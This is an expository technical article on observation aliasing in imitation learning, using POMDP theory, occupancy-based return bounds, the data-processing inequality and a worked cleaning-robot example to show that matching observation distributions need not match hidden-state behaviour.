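# Observation aliasing: why matching what is observed does not fix the hidden states

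## Hidden states, observations and imitation by matching distributions

Observation aliasing occurs when different states of an environment, or different mixtures of states, produce the same distribution of sensor readings. It causes trouble in imitation learning, where an agent learns a task from an expert's demonstrations without ever receiving a reward. A common way to imitate is to adjust the learner until its sensor readings have the same statistics as the expert's. When the sensors miss part of the world, these statistics can match perfectly even though the learner and the expert spend their time in quite different states. For example, a robot that sweeps dirt under the rug and a robot that carries it to the bin both produce pictures of a tidy floor.

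### Imitation without a reward

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, which is a number for each step, and the agent learns by trial and error to make the total as large as it can. For many tasks nobody has a good formula for the reward, but plenty of people can be recorded doing the task, and imitation starts from those recordings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the aim of imitation as performance close to the expert's on a reward that the learner never observes. An outsider can still use that reward to judge the agent, but it is missing from the training data.

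The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses the demonstrations to train a model that predicts the expert's action from the situation. Its known weakness is drift. A small mistake takes the learner into a situation the expert seldom met, where the model has few examples to draw on, so another mistake becomes more likely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot acts on its own.

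Xu, Li and Yu give a simple example in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020). An agent makes one choice at the start, then stays permanently in a state that gives a reward of either +1 or −1 per step. The expert chooses the good state with probability 0.9 and the clone with probability 0.85. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the expert spends 1 per cent of its discounted time in the starting state, so the difference in their action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits, is only 0.0005. Yet the expert's expected discounted reward is 79.2 and the clone's is 69.3. Their shares of discounted time in the good state differ by about 5 percentage points, which indicates the loss far better than the average difference in action probabilities does.

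The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shift from asking whether two policies (rules for choosing actions) take the same action in the same state to asking whether they produce the same long-run pattern of visits.

How badly cloning does in general is less settled than textbooks suggest. In the older theory, the reward lost grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues showed that, for deterministic experts and a model that shares its parameters across time steps, cloning with the logarithmic loss reduces this to linear growth, and to no growth if the total reward stays within a fixed range. The error can grow faster in continuous control, where a robot sets forces or positions on a sliding scale. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that it can grow as 2^H over H steps.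 *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a result by Simchowitz and others that changing the learning procedure alone cannot remove such growth. Cloning is still a respectable method, but matching visits directly targets the quantity that determines the return.

### States, observations and the channel between them

The standard model of an agent with imperfect sensors is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the environment is in a hidden state s, its full condition, which together with the agent's action determines the probabilities of what happens next. Instead of s, the agent gets an observation o (x in many papers), which is a sensor reading of the current state. The agent acts, a reward r follows, and the environment moves to a new state.

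The observation channel O links s to o. It is a table with one row per state, listing the probability of each observation in that state. In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the observation is the state. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2021) sets up the two models this way, with camera images as the observations.

Consider a cleaning robot. Its room is clean (C), has dirt hidden under the rug (H), or has visible dirt (V), and its camera has two possible readings:

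| Hidden state | "looks clean" | "looks dirty" |
|---|---|---|
| C: clean | 1 | 0 |
| H: dirt under the rug | 1 | 0 |
| V: visible dirt | 0 | 1 |

The rows for C and H are identical, so a single picture cannot distinguish C from H. Real channels are noisier, and identical rows are an extreme case that keeps the arithmetic short.

Two distributions summarise how a policy behaves over time. The state occupancy d is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each hidden state:

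d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γ^t · Pr(sₜ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. With γ = 0.99 the discount weights sum to 100, and one can think of the task as about 100 steps long. Where the reward depends on the action as well, the same formula applied to pairs of state and action gives the state–action occupancy. The observation marginal m is the discounted share of time that each single observation appears, and it follows from d through the channel:

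m(o) = Σₛ O(o | s) · d(s)

Both distributions ignore order. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* uses the phrase "bag of states" for the version computed from one recording, which includes the states that appeared but not when they appeared. Ignoring order is harmless if the reward depends only on the current state and action, because the occupancy already includes the discount weights. When states are hidden, the order of the observations may contain information that the bag leaves out.

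### How far apart two returns can be

To compare distributions one needs a distance. The total variation (TV) between P and Q is half the summed absolute difference:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. If someone flips a fair coin to choose between P and Q, then draws one sample from the chosen distribution and shows it to a guesser, the best possible guesser identifies the distribution correctly with probability ½(1 + TV).

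TV belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each member comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0, through the formula

D_f(P, Q) = Σₓ Q(x) · f(P(x)/Q(x))

Choosing f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives TV, and f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is also an f-divergence. It is the average of the KL divergences from P and from Q to the equal mixture of P and Q.

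Now the guarantee. A policy's return J is its expected discounted reward, and the occupancy turns it into a plain weighted sum:

J = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) · r(s)

Write E for the expert and L for the learner. Subtracting one return from the other gives

J_E − J_L = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ (d_E(s) − d_L(s)) · r(s)

Suppose every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax. Each term of the sum is then at most |d_E(s) − d_L(s)| · Rmax in size, and the absolute differences add up to twice the TV. Therefore

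|J_E − J_L| ≤ 2·Rmax/(1 − γ) · TV(d_E, d_L)

The appendix to *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* proves this inequality for state–action occupancies, and the same proof works here. The left side is the return gap, which in the fork example is 79.2 − 69.3 = 9.9. The TV between the two state occupancies in that example is 0.0495, so the right side is 2 × 100 × 0.0495 = 9.9. Since the two sides are equal, no smaller constant works in general.

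If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, the bound halves. Subtract Rmax/2 from every reward: both returns drop by the same amount, the gap stays put, and the shifted rewards are at most Rmax/2 in size. The result is

|J_E − J_L| ≤ Rmax/(1 − γ) · TV(d_E, d_L)

Papers differ on these factors of two, which causes confusion. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lets rewards range from −Rmax to Rmax, as Xu and colleagues do. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses rewards that start at 0, which gives the smaller constant. Rafailov and colleagues also give the smaller constant but define Rmax only as the largest reward, which works if no reward is negative. The fork has rewards as low as −1, so the smaller constant would cap the gap at 4.95 when the true gap is 9.9. Other papers scale TV to run from 0 to 2, or leave out the factor 1 − γ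 in the occupancy. Throughout, occupancies sum to 1, TV runs from 0 to 1, and the constant is 2·Rmax/(1 − γ) for |r| ≤ Rmax and half that for rewards in [0, Rmax].

The same appendix gives a weaker guarantee for cloning. An average action error of ε, measured in TV over the expert's states, can become an occupancy difference of up to ε/(1 − γ), which the return bound multiplies by another 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the total factor is 10,000 instead of 100. This compares worst-case bounds, so it does not show that cloning is worse on every task.

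The derivation does not require the learner to see the state, so the inequality holds in a POMDP as well as in an MDP. If the states of both agents are recorded, an engineer can estimate the right-hand side by measuring the distance between the occupancies, and can then reduce that distance. An engineer who has only observations can reduce the distance between the observation marginals, but that distance does not appear in the bound.

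### Adversarial imitation

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced a well-known way to shrink such a divergence, called GAIL. The method alternates between training a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the learner's state–action pairs from the expert's, and improving the policy by reinforcement learning. The discriminator's output replaces the missing reward, so the policy moves towards pairs that look like the expert's. With the best possible discriminator, the objective equals the JS divergence between the two occupancies, up to a constant. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid body walk, GAIL reached the expert's performance with every size of dataset, while cloning never passed 60 per cent of that level. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

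A small JS divergence bounds TV through TV ≤ √(2·JS), but the square root means that TV can be much larger than the JS divergence. A JS divergence of 0.01 still allows a TV of 0.14. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, that TV allows a return gap of 14 out of a possible 100.

Later versions change what the discriminator receives. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) dropped the actions and gave the discriminator pairs of consecutive states, or stacks of three consecutive frames for video. A single frame does not show how fast a body is moving, which is a mild form of aliasing. Rafailov and colleagues compare learned internal summaries of the images and actions so far. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) is a recent example of work on the state-only problem. It belongs to a family of methods that replace the JS divergence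 with a distance that accounts for how far apart the states are.

The choice of what to compare also matters outside robotics. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) treats a language model's text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so no part of the state is hidden. But its method matches the distribution of features computed from whole responses, so it treats two responses with the same features as identical, however different their wording.

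### Two robots with the same pictures

The following example returns to the cleaning robot and uses invented numbers. The expert removes the dirt, while the learner mostly pushes it under the rug. The reward is 1 at each step when the room is clean and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.99. The demonstrations contain only pictures, not actions.

| | C | H | V | "looks clean" | "looks dirty" | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
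| Expert | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 85 |
| Learner | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 |

The first three columns of numbers are the state occupancies. Adding C and H gives the share of "looks clean", which is 0.90 for both robots, so the observation marginals are identical (TV = 0). The TV between the state occupancies is ½(0.75 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.75. By the data-processing inequality, the TV between the observation marginals can never exceed the TV between the state occupancies. Each return is 100 times the share of time in C. The returns differ by 75, which is the most the bound permits, since rewards lie between 0 and 1 and 100 × 0.75 = 75.

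When a discriminator is trained on single pictures, its best estimate of the probability that the learner produced a given picture is exactly one half for both pictures. The policy therefore gets the same score whatever it does, so training has no signal for improving it. A discriminator with access to the true state would put that probability at about 0.11 in C and 0.94 in H, and would strongly steer the learner away from the rug. In the guessing game, a guesser who sees the state is right 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for one who sees only the picture.

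The damage depends on the reward as well as the camera. If the reward had depended only on the picture, the two robots would have earned the same.

### Two meanings of "observation"

Work on "imitation from observation" often does not address hidden states, despite its name. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) proves that a learner can come close to the expert's performance using observation sequences without actions, with a number of samples that does not depend on how many distinct observations exist. A footnote explains that the paper uses "observation" instead of the usual "state" to stress that there are very many of them. In the paper's model, the next observation depends only on the current observation and the action, and the cost depends only on the observation, so the observation is the full state and the learner lacks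 only the expert's actions.

The cleaning robot violates both conditions, so the theorem, though correct, does not apply to it. If the robot lifts the rug after a picture that looks clean, the next picture shows dirt in H but not in C, so the current picture and the action do not determine the probabilities of the next picture. The reward also differs between H and C, although the current picture is the same.

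Papers in this field often mix the terms "state" and "observation". In the survey *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) use "learning from observation" and "state-only imitation learning" as names for the same subject, and include under it both recordings of true states and partial observations such as video. Torabi and colleagues call images "visual state representations", though they concede that with images the state may not be fully observable. A paper's terminology is therefore a poor guide to whether its guarantee covers hidden states. It is better to check whether, in the paper's model, the matched variable and the action together determine the probabilities of that variable's next value, and whether the matched variable determines the reward.

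## What the data-processing inequality does and does not guarantee

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, guarantees that if two robots share a camera, their pictures cannot differ by more than their state occupancies do. Identical occupancies therefore produce identical observations, but a designer who has matched only the observations cannot conclude that the states match. The two cleaning robots, for example, produced identical pictures although their state occupancies were far apart.

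### The inequality and its proof

Write m_L and m_E for the observation marginals of the learner and the expert. For every f-divergence,

D_f(m_L, m_E) ≤ D_f(d_L, d_E)

*Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2023) gives the intuition that two distributions are easier to distinguish with clean or full data than with noisy or partial data. In the guessing game, a guesser who has the hidden state can always draw an observation from that state's row of the channel and guess from that alone. The guesser therefore cannot do worse with the state than with only an observation, which proves the inequality for TV.

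The general proof uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex function f, the value of f at an average is at most the average of the values of f. Suppose for simplicity that the expert spends some time in every state, and let w(s) = d_L(s)/d_E(s) be the ratio of the learner's time in s to the expert's. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the expert is in state s when the observation is o is

d_E(s | o) = O(o | s) · d_E(s) / m_E(o)

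Averaging w with these probabilities gives the ratio of the two observation marginals:

Σₛ d_E(s | o) · w(s) = Σₛ O(o | s) · d_L(s) / m_E(o) = m_L(o) / m_E(o)

Put this into the definition of the divergence and apply Jensen's inequality for each observation:

D_f(m_L, m_E) = Σₒ m_E(o) · f(Σₛ d_E(s | o) · w(s))

≤ Σₒ m_E(o) · Σₛ d_E(s | o) · f(w(s))

= Σₛ d_E(s) · f(w(s)) = D_f(d_L, d_E)

The last line holds because summing m_E(o) · d_E(s | o) over all observations gives d_E(s). Polyanskiy and Wu's version also covers states the expert never visits.

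In the cleaning robot example, the ratio w is 2/17 in C, where the learner spends far less time than the expert, and 16 in H, where it spends far more. When the expert's picture looks clean, the room is in C with probability 17/18 and in H with probability 1/18, so the average ratio is 17/18 × 2/17 + 1/18 × 16 = 1. The two large discrepancies cancel and, since f(1) = 0, contribute nothing to the divergence between the pictures.

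If a learner's state occupancy is within 0.05 of the expert's in TV, the inequality guarantees that its pictures are also within 0.05 of the expert's. It follows that if the pictures are 0.30 apart, the states are at least 0.30 apart, so a gap between the pictures can serve as a warning. But if the pictures are 0 apart, the inequality guarantees only that the states are at least 0 apart, which is true of any two distributions.

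The data-processing inequality and the return bound from the previous section do not together show that a small TV(m_L, m_E) implies a small return gap. The return bound says that the return gap is at most a multiple of TV(d_L, d_E), and the data-processing inequality says that TV(m_L, m_E) is at most TV(d_L, d_E). Two quantities with the same upper bound need not be related. A mismatch in the observations also does not prove that the learner gets a lower return, since the states where the two agents differ may have the same reward.

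### Where the rest of the divergence goes

For the KL divergence, the difference between the two sides has an exact formula. It comes from the chain rule, which splits the KL divergence between two joint distributions into a part for one variable and a part for the other variable given the first. Apply it to the joint distribution of state and observation, taking the state first. Given the state, both agents' observations come from the same row of the channel, so the second part is zero and the joint divergence equals KL(d_L, d_E). Taking the observation first gives a different split of the same number. Therefore

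KL(d_L, d_E) = KL(m_L, m_E) + Σₒ m_L(o) · KL(d_L(· | o), d_E(· | o))

The last term compares the states behind each observation, averaged over the observations the learner produces. This is the hidden term, the part of the difference that aliasing conceals. It is never negative, so the data-processing inequality for KL also follows from the formula.

With natural logarithms the unit of KL is the nat. For the cleaning robot, the divergence from learner to expert is

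0.10 · ln(0.10/0.85) + 0.80 · ln(0.80/0.05) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.10) ≈ −0.21 + 2.22 + 0 ≈ 2.0 nats

The observation term is 0 because the pictures have the same distribution. When a picture looks clean, the learner's room is in C with probability 1/9 and H with probability 8/9, while the expert's probabilities are 17/18 and 1/18. The KL divergence from the learner's distribution to the expert's is 2.23 nats. Pictures that look clean make up 0.90 of the learner's total, and pictures that look dirty add nothing because they come only from V. The hidden term is thus 0.90 × 2.23 ≈ 2.0 nats, which is the whole divergence. KL is not symmetric, so the total from expert to learner is different, about 1.7 nats, but it also comes entirely from the hidden term.

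A slightly better camera still leaves most of the difference in state occupancies hidden. Suppose dirt under the rug leaves a lump, so that one in five pictures of state H looks dirty. All three rows of the channel then differ from one another. With the same state occupancies as before, the share of pictures that look dirty is 0.26 for the learner and 0.11 for the expert. The observation term rises from 0 to 0.087 nats, and the remaining 1.92 nats, or 96 per cent of the total, stay hidden.

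Suppose an inspector receives independent samples from the learner and wants odds of 1,000 to 1 that they did not come from the expert. Each sample adds its KL divergence to the log odds on average, and ln 1,000 is about 6.9, so the inspector needs about four samples of the hidden state or about 80 pictures from the better camera. No number of separate pictures from the original camera is enough.

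In *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) derived the same kind of split for a problem where the states are visible but the expert's actions are missing. If the expert and the learner have the same dynamics, the KL divergence between their state-action occupancies equals the divergence between their pairs of consecutive states, plus a term for how their actions differ given the pair. That term is zero if only one action can produce each transition. It can be positive for a robotic hand with redundant joints, where many combinations of forces produce the same change of pose. Yang and colleagues note that matching states and actions implies matching the transitions, but not vice versa.

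### When nothing is lost

The KL formula also shows when the two sides are equal. The hidden term is zero exactly when, for every observation the learner produces, the hidden states behind it have the same probabilities under both agents. The observation is then a sufficient statistic for telling the two occupancies apart, so also knowing the state does not help.

A sensor can discard a great deal of information and still satisfy this condition. Polyanskiy and Wu give the example of a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, both symmetric around zero, where only the absolute value of the sample is observed. Losing the sign does not make the distributions harder to distinguish, because plus and minus are equally likely under both.

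Similarly, suppose a lazier learner for the cleaning robot spends 0.68 of its time in C, 0.04 in H and 0.28 in V. Its ratio of C to H is 17 to 1, the same as the expert's. The TV between the state occupancies is 0.18, and so is the TV between the observation marginals, even though this is the same camera that hid the entire difference in the earlier example. Whether the two TVs are equal therefore depends on the policies as well as the sensor, so testing the camera alone cannot establish equality unless the camera identifies every state.

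*Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) proves that sufficiency gives equality for a broad class of divergences, but leaves open whether equality implies sufficiency. It does for KL, by the chain rule, but not for TV. For example, a learner with shares of 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49 in C, H and V spends less time than the expert in both C and H, so the two differences have the same sign and do not cancel. The TV is therefore 0.39 for both states and pictures, even though the ratio of C to H has changed to 50 to 1. In KL, this change adds a small hidden term of about 0.008 nats.

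An engineer cannot confirm from separate pictures that the hidden term is small. Every learner that spends 0.10 of its time in V and divides the other 0.90 between C and H produces the same distribution of pictures. One of these learners has the expert's own occupancy and a hidden term of zero, while another has the rug-stuffing robot's occupancy and a hidden term of 2.0 nats. A statistical test that uses only separate pictures must give the same result, on average, for both. More data will sharpen the estimate of 0.90 but will give no information about how that time is divided between C and H.

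Knowing the channel exactly does not solve this, because both learners are consistent with the same channel. Logging the learner's true states in a simulator is not enough either, because the expert's states are still missing. Unless the order of the pictures helps, the engineer needs information about both agents' states or an argument from outside the data, such as a proof that the robot cannot lift the rug.

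### Two cameras

The proof used the same table O for both agents. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) includes this premise when it states that applying a "common" deterministic mapping to two distributions can only make them more similar. If the learner and the expert have different sensors, the inequality can fail.

Suppose the expert keeps the original camera, while the learner has a more sensitive one that registers a stain on the floorboards as dirt in one picture out of five. Pushing dirt under the rug drags the rug over the stain, which stops the false alarms.

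| Hidden state | Expert's camera: "looks clean" | Learner's camera: "looks clean" |
|---|---|---|
| C: clean | 1 | 0.8 |
| H: dirt under the rug | 1 | 1 |
| V: visible dirt | 0 | 0 |

If the learner copies the expert perfectly, with shares of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, the TV between the state occupancies is 0. The expert's pictures look clean with probability 0.90, but the learner's look clean with probability only 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.73, so the TV between the observation marginals is 0.17. The inequality fails here because the observation TV is larger than the state TV.

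Training would then make matters worse. To match the expert's pictures, the learner needs 0.8 · d(C) + d(H) = 0.90. The shares of C and H add up to at most 1, so d(C) can be at most 0.5 and d(H) must be at least 0.5. Every learner that matches the pictures therefore keeps dirt under the rug for at least half of its discounted time, and its return is at most 50, compared with the expert's 85. The objective here penalises the correct behaviour, whereas with a shared camera it only failed to favour that behaviour over hiding dirt.

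The chain rule locates the fault. With separate channels O_L and O_E, the two ways of splitting the joint divergence give

KL(d_L, d_E) + Σₛ d_L(s) · KL(O_L(· | s), O_E(· | s)) = KL(m_L, m_E) + hidden term

The extra sum on the left measures how differently the two sensors respond to the same state. It can make the observation term larger than the state term, and someone who has only the observations cannot separate the effect of different sensors from the effect of different states.

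Different sensors are common in practice, for instance when a robot learns from videos of people. *Seeing Differently, Acting Similarly* (2021) gives the expert and the learner separate mappings from the same states to their own observations. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021) treats them as two POMDPs whose states and actions may also differ. Theory papers more often assume that the sensors are the same. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, assume that both agents act in the same POMDP, and say that relaxing this would lead to mismatched dynamics and visual domain adaptation. A shared observation channel is enough for the inequality above. The dynamics may differ, because the proof takes the two occupancies as given, whatever dynamics produced them.

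A single camera can also violate the premise if the robot can aim it. An expert that points the camera at the corners and a learner that points it at the ceiling will get different pictures of the same room. Including the camera's direction in the hidden state fixes this. The channel is then the same for both, and pointing the camera in the wrong direction counts as a difference between their hidden states.

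### Wasserstein distances need another condition

Some imitation methods replace the JS divergence with the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. W is not an f-divergence in general, so the data-processing inequality is not guaranteed to hold for it.

Suppose an expert always parks 1 centimetre from a wall and a learner always parks 2 centimetres away. The Wasserstein distance between their positions is 1. If both use the same sensor, which multiplies the position by ten, the Wasserstein distance between their readings is 10, but every f-divergence stays the same because the sensor loses no information.

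Rudolf and Schweizer (2015), in *Perturbation theory for Markov chains via Wasserstein distance*, give the condition that is missing. For each pair of states, divide the Wasserstein distance between their rows of the channel by the distance between the states themselves, and let τ be the largest such ratio. Then

W(m_L, m_E) ≤ τ · W(d_L, d_E)

The observations are guaranteed to be no further apart than the states only if τ is at most 1. TV always meets this condition because it is the Wasserstein distance with every pair of different states at distance 1, and two rows of the channel can never be more than 1 apart in TV. Rudolf and Schweizer note that no such bound is available in general for other distances.

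*Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal et al., 2026) uses the same kind of constant in a reinforcement-learning method that compresses states with an encoder and maps them back with a decoder. The relevant factor is the product of the encoder's constant and the decoder's. Compressing harder makes the encoder's constant smaller, but if the bottleneck is too narrow, the decoder needs a large constant to compensate.

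A small τ restores the guarantee only in the direction from states to observations. In the original cleaning example, C and H have identical rows, so moving time from C to H leaves the Wasserstein distance between the picture distributions at 0, no matter how far apart we place the two states.

### Minimising a lower bound

In imitation learning, a method that matches observations minimises the divergence between observations, but its designer cares about the divergence between hidden states, which the data-processing inequality allows to be larger. Wang, Karnwal and Atanasov (2022), in *Latent Policies for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, name this as a limitation of their own method, LAPAL, in which the states are fully visible and the compressed variable is the action. An encoder turns the commands to a robot's joints into a four-dimensional "latent action", and GAIL then compares pairs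 of state and latent action. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence that LAPAL minimises is a lower bound on the divergence between the original state–action occupancies. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy can be suboptimal once a decoder has turned its latent actions back into joint commands.

The LAPAL experiments give only weak evidence of actual harm. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six action dimensions, the paper describes the version with a fixed encoder as suboptimal and conjectures that the lower bound is responsible. But the caption to the same results describes LAPAL as on par with GAIL on that task, and each curve averages only three random seeds. On a humanoid body with 17 action dimensions, LAPAL reached the expert's level and plain GAIL did not, even though the compression was much stronger.

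The decoder is one plausible reason for the good result. Wang and colleagues train it only on expert demonstrations, so the joint commands it produces from a given latent action tend to resemble the expert's, which would keep the hidden term small. A camera has no counterpart to this decoder. If a picture shows a tidy floor, the learner's own behaviour determines whether the dirt is in the bin or under the rug.

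LAPAL also has a version that trains the encoder together with the discriminator to make the expert and the learner as easy to distinguish as possible. This raises the lower bound towards the quantity it bounds. A designer who matches camera images can train image features in the same way, but even the best features cannot recover a difference that the camera never recorded.

Let A be the divergence between observations and B the divergence between states. The data-processing inequality guarantees only that A ≤ B, so reducing A from 0.5 to 0 removes the guarantee that B is at least 0.5 without putting an upper bound on B. B can even rise while A falls. Suppose a learner starts with shares of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 in C, H and V, so that the TV between the pictures and the TV between the states are both 0.25. If training turns it into the rug-stuffing robot, the TV between the pictures falls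 to 0, and the training curve looks like a complete success, even though the TV between the states rises to 0.75.

Comparing observations can still rule out some learners. With a shared camera, any learner that has the expert's state occupancy also has the expert's observation marginal, so a learner with a different observation marginal cannot have the expert's state occupancy. In the cleaning example, matching the observation marginal fixes the share of V at 0.10 but leaves open the split between C and H, on which the reward depends.

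An upper bound on the state divergence would be much more useful, because reducing the bound to zero would also reduce the divergence to zero. Giammarino and colleagues give one for summaries of whole histories, assuming that a summary determines the probabilities of the hidden states in the same way for both agents. For missing actions, Yang and colleagues show that, once the transitions match, the hidden term is at most a constant minus the entropy of the learner's state–action occupancy, which measures how evenly that occupancy is spread. Their method therefore rewards the learner for spreading its visits and actions more evenly.

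The same idea would only partly help the cleaning robot, and only if the designer could log the learner's hidden states during training. Among the learners that match the pictures, the most evenly spread one has shares of 0.45 in C, 0.45 in H and 0.10 in V. Its KL divergence to the expert is 0.70 nats instead of 2.0, and its return is 45 instead of 10. That return is still well below the expert's 85, because the pictures don't show whether the expert preferred C or H.

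## How far state occupancies can differ behind one observation distribution

With the cleaning camera, a learner that matches the expert's pictures can still split its time between C and H in any proportion. Other sensors leave more or less freedom, and we can calculate how much using linear algebra.

### The set of matching occupancies

Fix an observation marginal m. An occupancy d produces it if no share d(s) is negative and

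Σₛ O(o | s) · d(s) = m(o) for every observation o

Adding these equations over all observations shows that the shares d(s) sum to 1. The solutions form a region with flat sides. For the cleaning robot, this region is a line segment from (0.90, 0, 0.10) to (0, 0.90, 0.10), with the shares in the order C, H, V. Its two ends are 0.90 apart in TV. The expert, at (0.85, 0.05, 0.10), is close to the first end, so the furthest learner with the same pictures is at the second end, 0.85 away, and never has a clean room. The rug-stuffing robot is closer to the expert, at a distance of 0.75.

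Now take two agents and let z(s) = d_L(s) − d_E(s) be the difference between their shares. Subtracting the expert's equations from the learner's shows that the two occupancies are aliased exactly when

Σₛ O(o | s) · z(s) = 0 for every observation o

The vectors z that satisfy this form the null space of the channel. Its dimension is the number of states minus the channel's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows. The original camera has three states and rank 2, so its null space is a line. The only way a learner can change its state occupancies without changing the distribution of pictures is to move time between C and H.

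An alias also requires the expert to spend some time in C or H, because it moves time out of one of those states and no state's share can fall below zero. If an expert always leaves dirt in plain view, it spends no time in C or H, so no other occupancy produces the same distribution of pictures.

In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) use a short argument to show that a sensor with any exact alias also has one of the largest possible size. The entries of any nonzero z in the null space sum to zero, so the positive entries and the negative entries have the same total size t. Dividing the positive entries by t gives one mixture of states, and dividing the sizes of the negative entries by t gives another. These two mixtures produce the same observations but have no state in common, so the TV between them is 1. Liu, Chung and colleagues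 conclude that the rank equals the number of states exactly when no two mixtures without a common state produce the same observations.

### Identical rows, noise and mixtures

The simplest aliases occur when many states have identical rows and so give the same image. C and H are an example, and the problem is visible when their rows are compared.

Noise causes a milder problem. Suppose a sensor distinguishes two states correctly 51 per cent of the time. Its rows are (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), which are linearly independent, so there is no exact alias. But if one agent spends all its time in the first state and another spends all its time in the second, their distributions of readings are only 0.02 apart in TV. An engineer can still measure the difference with enough data.

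More data does not help when each state produces a different distribution of observations but some different mixtures of states produce the same one. For example, suppose a robot picks parts from four bins. The hidden state is the bin, and the camera records only the part. One bin holds red parts and another holds blue parts, each half round and half square. The other two hold round parts and square parts, each half red and half blue.

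| Bin | red round | red square | blue round | blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Round | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Square | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |

Any two bins are easy to distinguish. The TV is 1 between the red and blue rows and between the round and square rows, and ½ between every other pair. Someone who sees one part and has to decide which of two known bins it came from will be right at least 75 per cent of the time.

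Suppose the expert divides its time evenly between the red and blue bins, while the learner divides its time evenly between the round and square bins. The expert's parts have probabilities ½ · (½, ½, 0, 0) + ½ · (0, 0, ½, ½) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the learner's parts have probabilities ½ · (½, 0, ½, 0) + ½ · (0, ½, 0, ½) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The observation marginals are identical, but the two robots never use the same bin, so the total variation distance between their state occupancies is 1.

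The null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1, −1), with the bins in the table's order. A learner can therefore move equal amounts of time from the red and blue bins to the round and square bins. If the expert's shares are 0.60 for red and 0.40 for blue, the furthest alias is (0.20, 0, 0.40, 0.40), at a TV of 0.80. If the expert uses only the red bin, it has no alias, because the blue bin has no time to move.

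The four bins are a small piece of a construction in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022). The construction shows that planning in a POMDP can be hard even when the observation distributions of every two states are at least ½ apart in TV. The environment picks one clause of a logical formula at random and represents it by one of two states, chosen by a coin toss. For every clause, an even mix of its two states gives uniform observations, so the observations contain no information about which clause was picked. The agent sets the formula's variables one by one and earns a reward if the hidden clause comes out true. It can be sure of the reward only if its settings make every clause true, so planning is as hard as solving the formula.

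Even two successive readings can distinguish every pair of states without distinguishing every pair of mixtures. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with four states, in which the environment alternates either between states 1 and 2 or between states 3 and 4. A sensor with two symbols, A and B, gives A with probability 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in states 1 to 4. States 1 and 3 have the same probabilities for the current reading, but the next reading is A with probability 0.8 after state 1 and 0.2 after state 3. An even mix of states 1 and 3 gives each of the four possible pairs of readings with probability ¼, and so does an even mix of states 2 and 4, so distinguishing these mixtures takes a third reading.

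*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) also uses a pairwise test. It distinguishes two states by a random weighted sum of their observation probabilities, which almost always works if those probabilities differ for at least one action and observation in the sum. Pairwise tests are suited to listing an environment's states, but matching marginals requires the stronger property because an occupancy is a mixture of states.

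### What the dynamics rule out

Not every distribution over states is the occupancy of some policy. Let μ be the distribution of the starting state, P(s′ | s, a) the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and d(s, a) the state–action occupancy. Every occupancy satisfies a balance equation:

d(s′) = (1 − γ) · μ(s′) + γ · Σₛ Σₐ d(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a)

The share of time spent in a state s′ equals the share from episodes that start there plus the share from moves into it. Two occupancies with the same observation distribution are a danger only if both satisfy this equation. A robot without access to the hidden state is restricted further, because it cannot choose different actions in two states after the same history.

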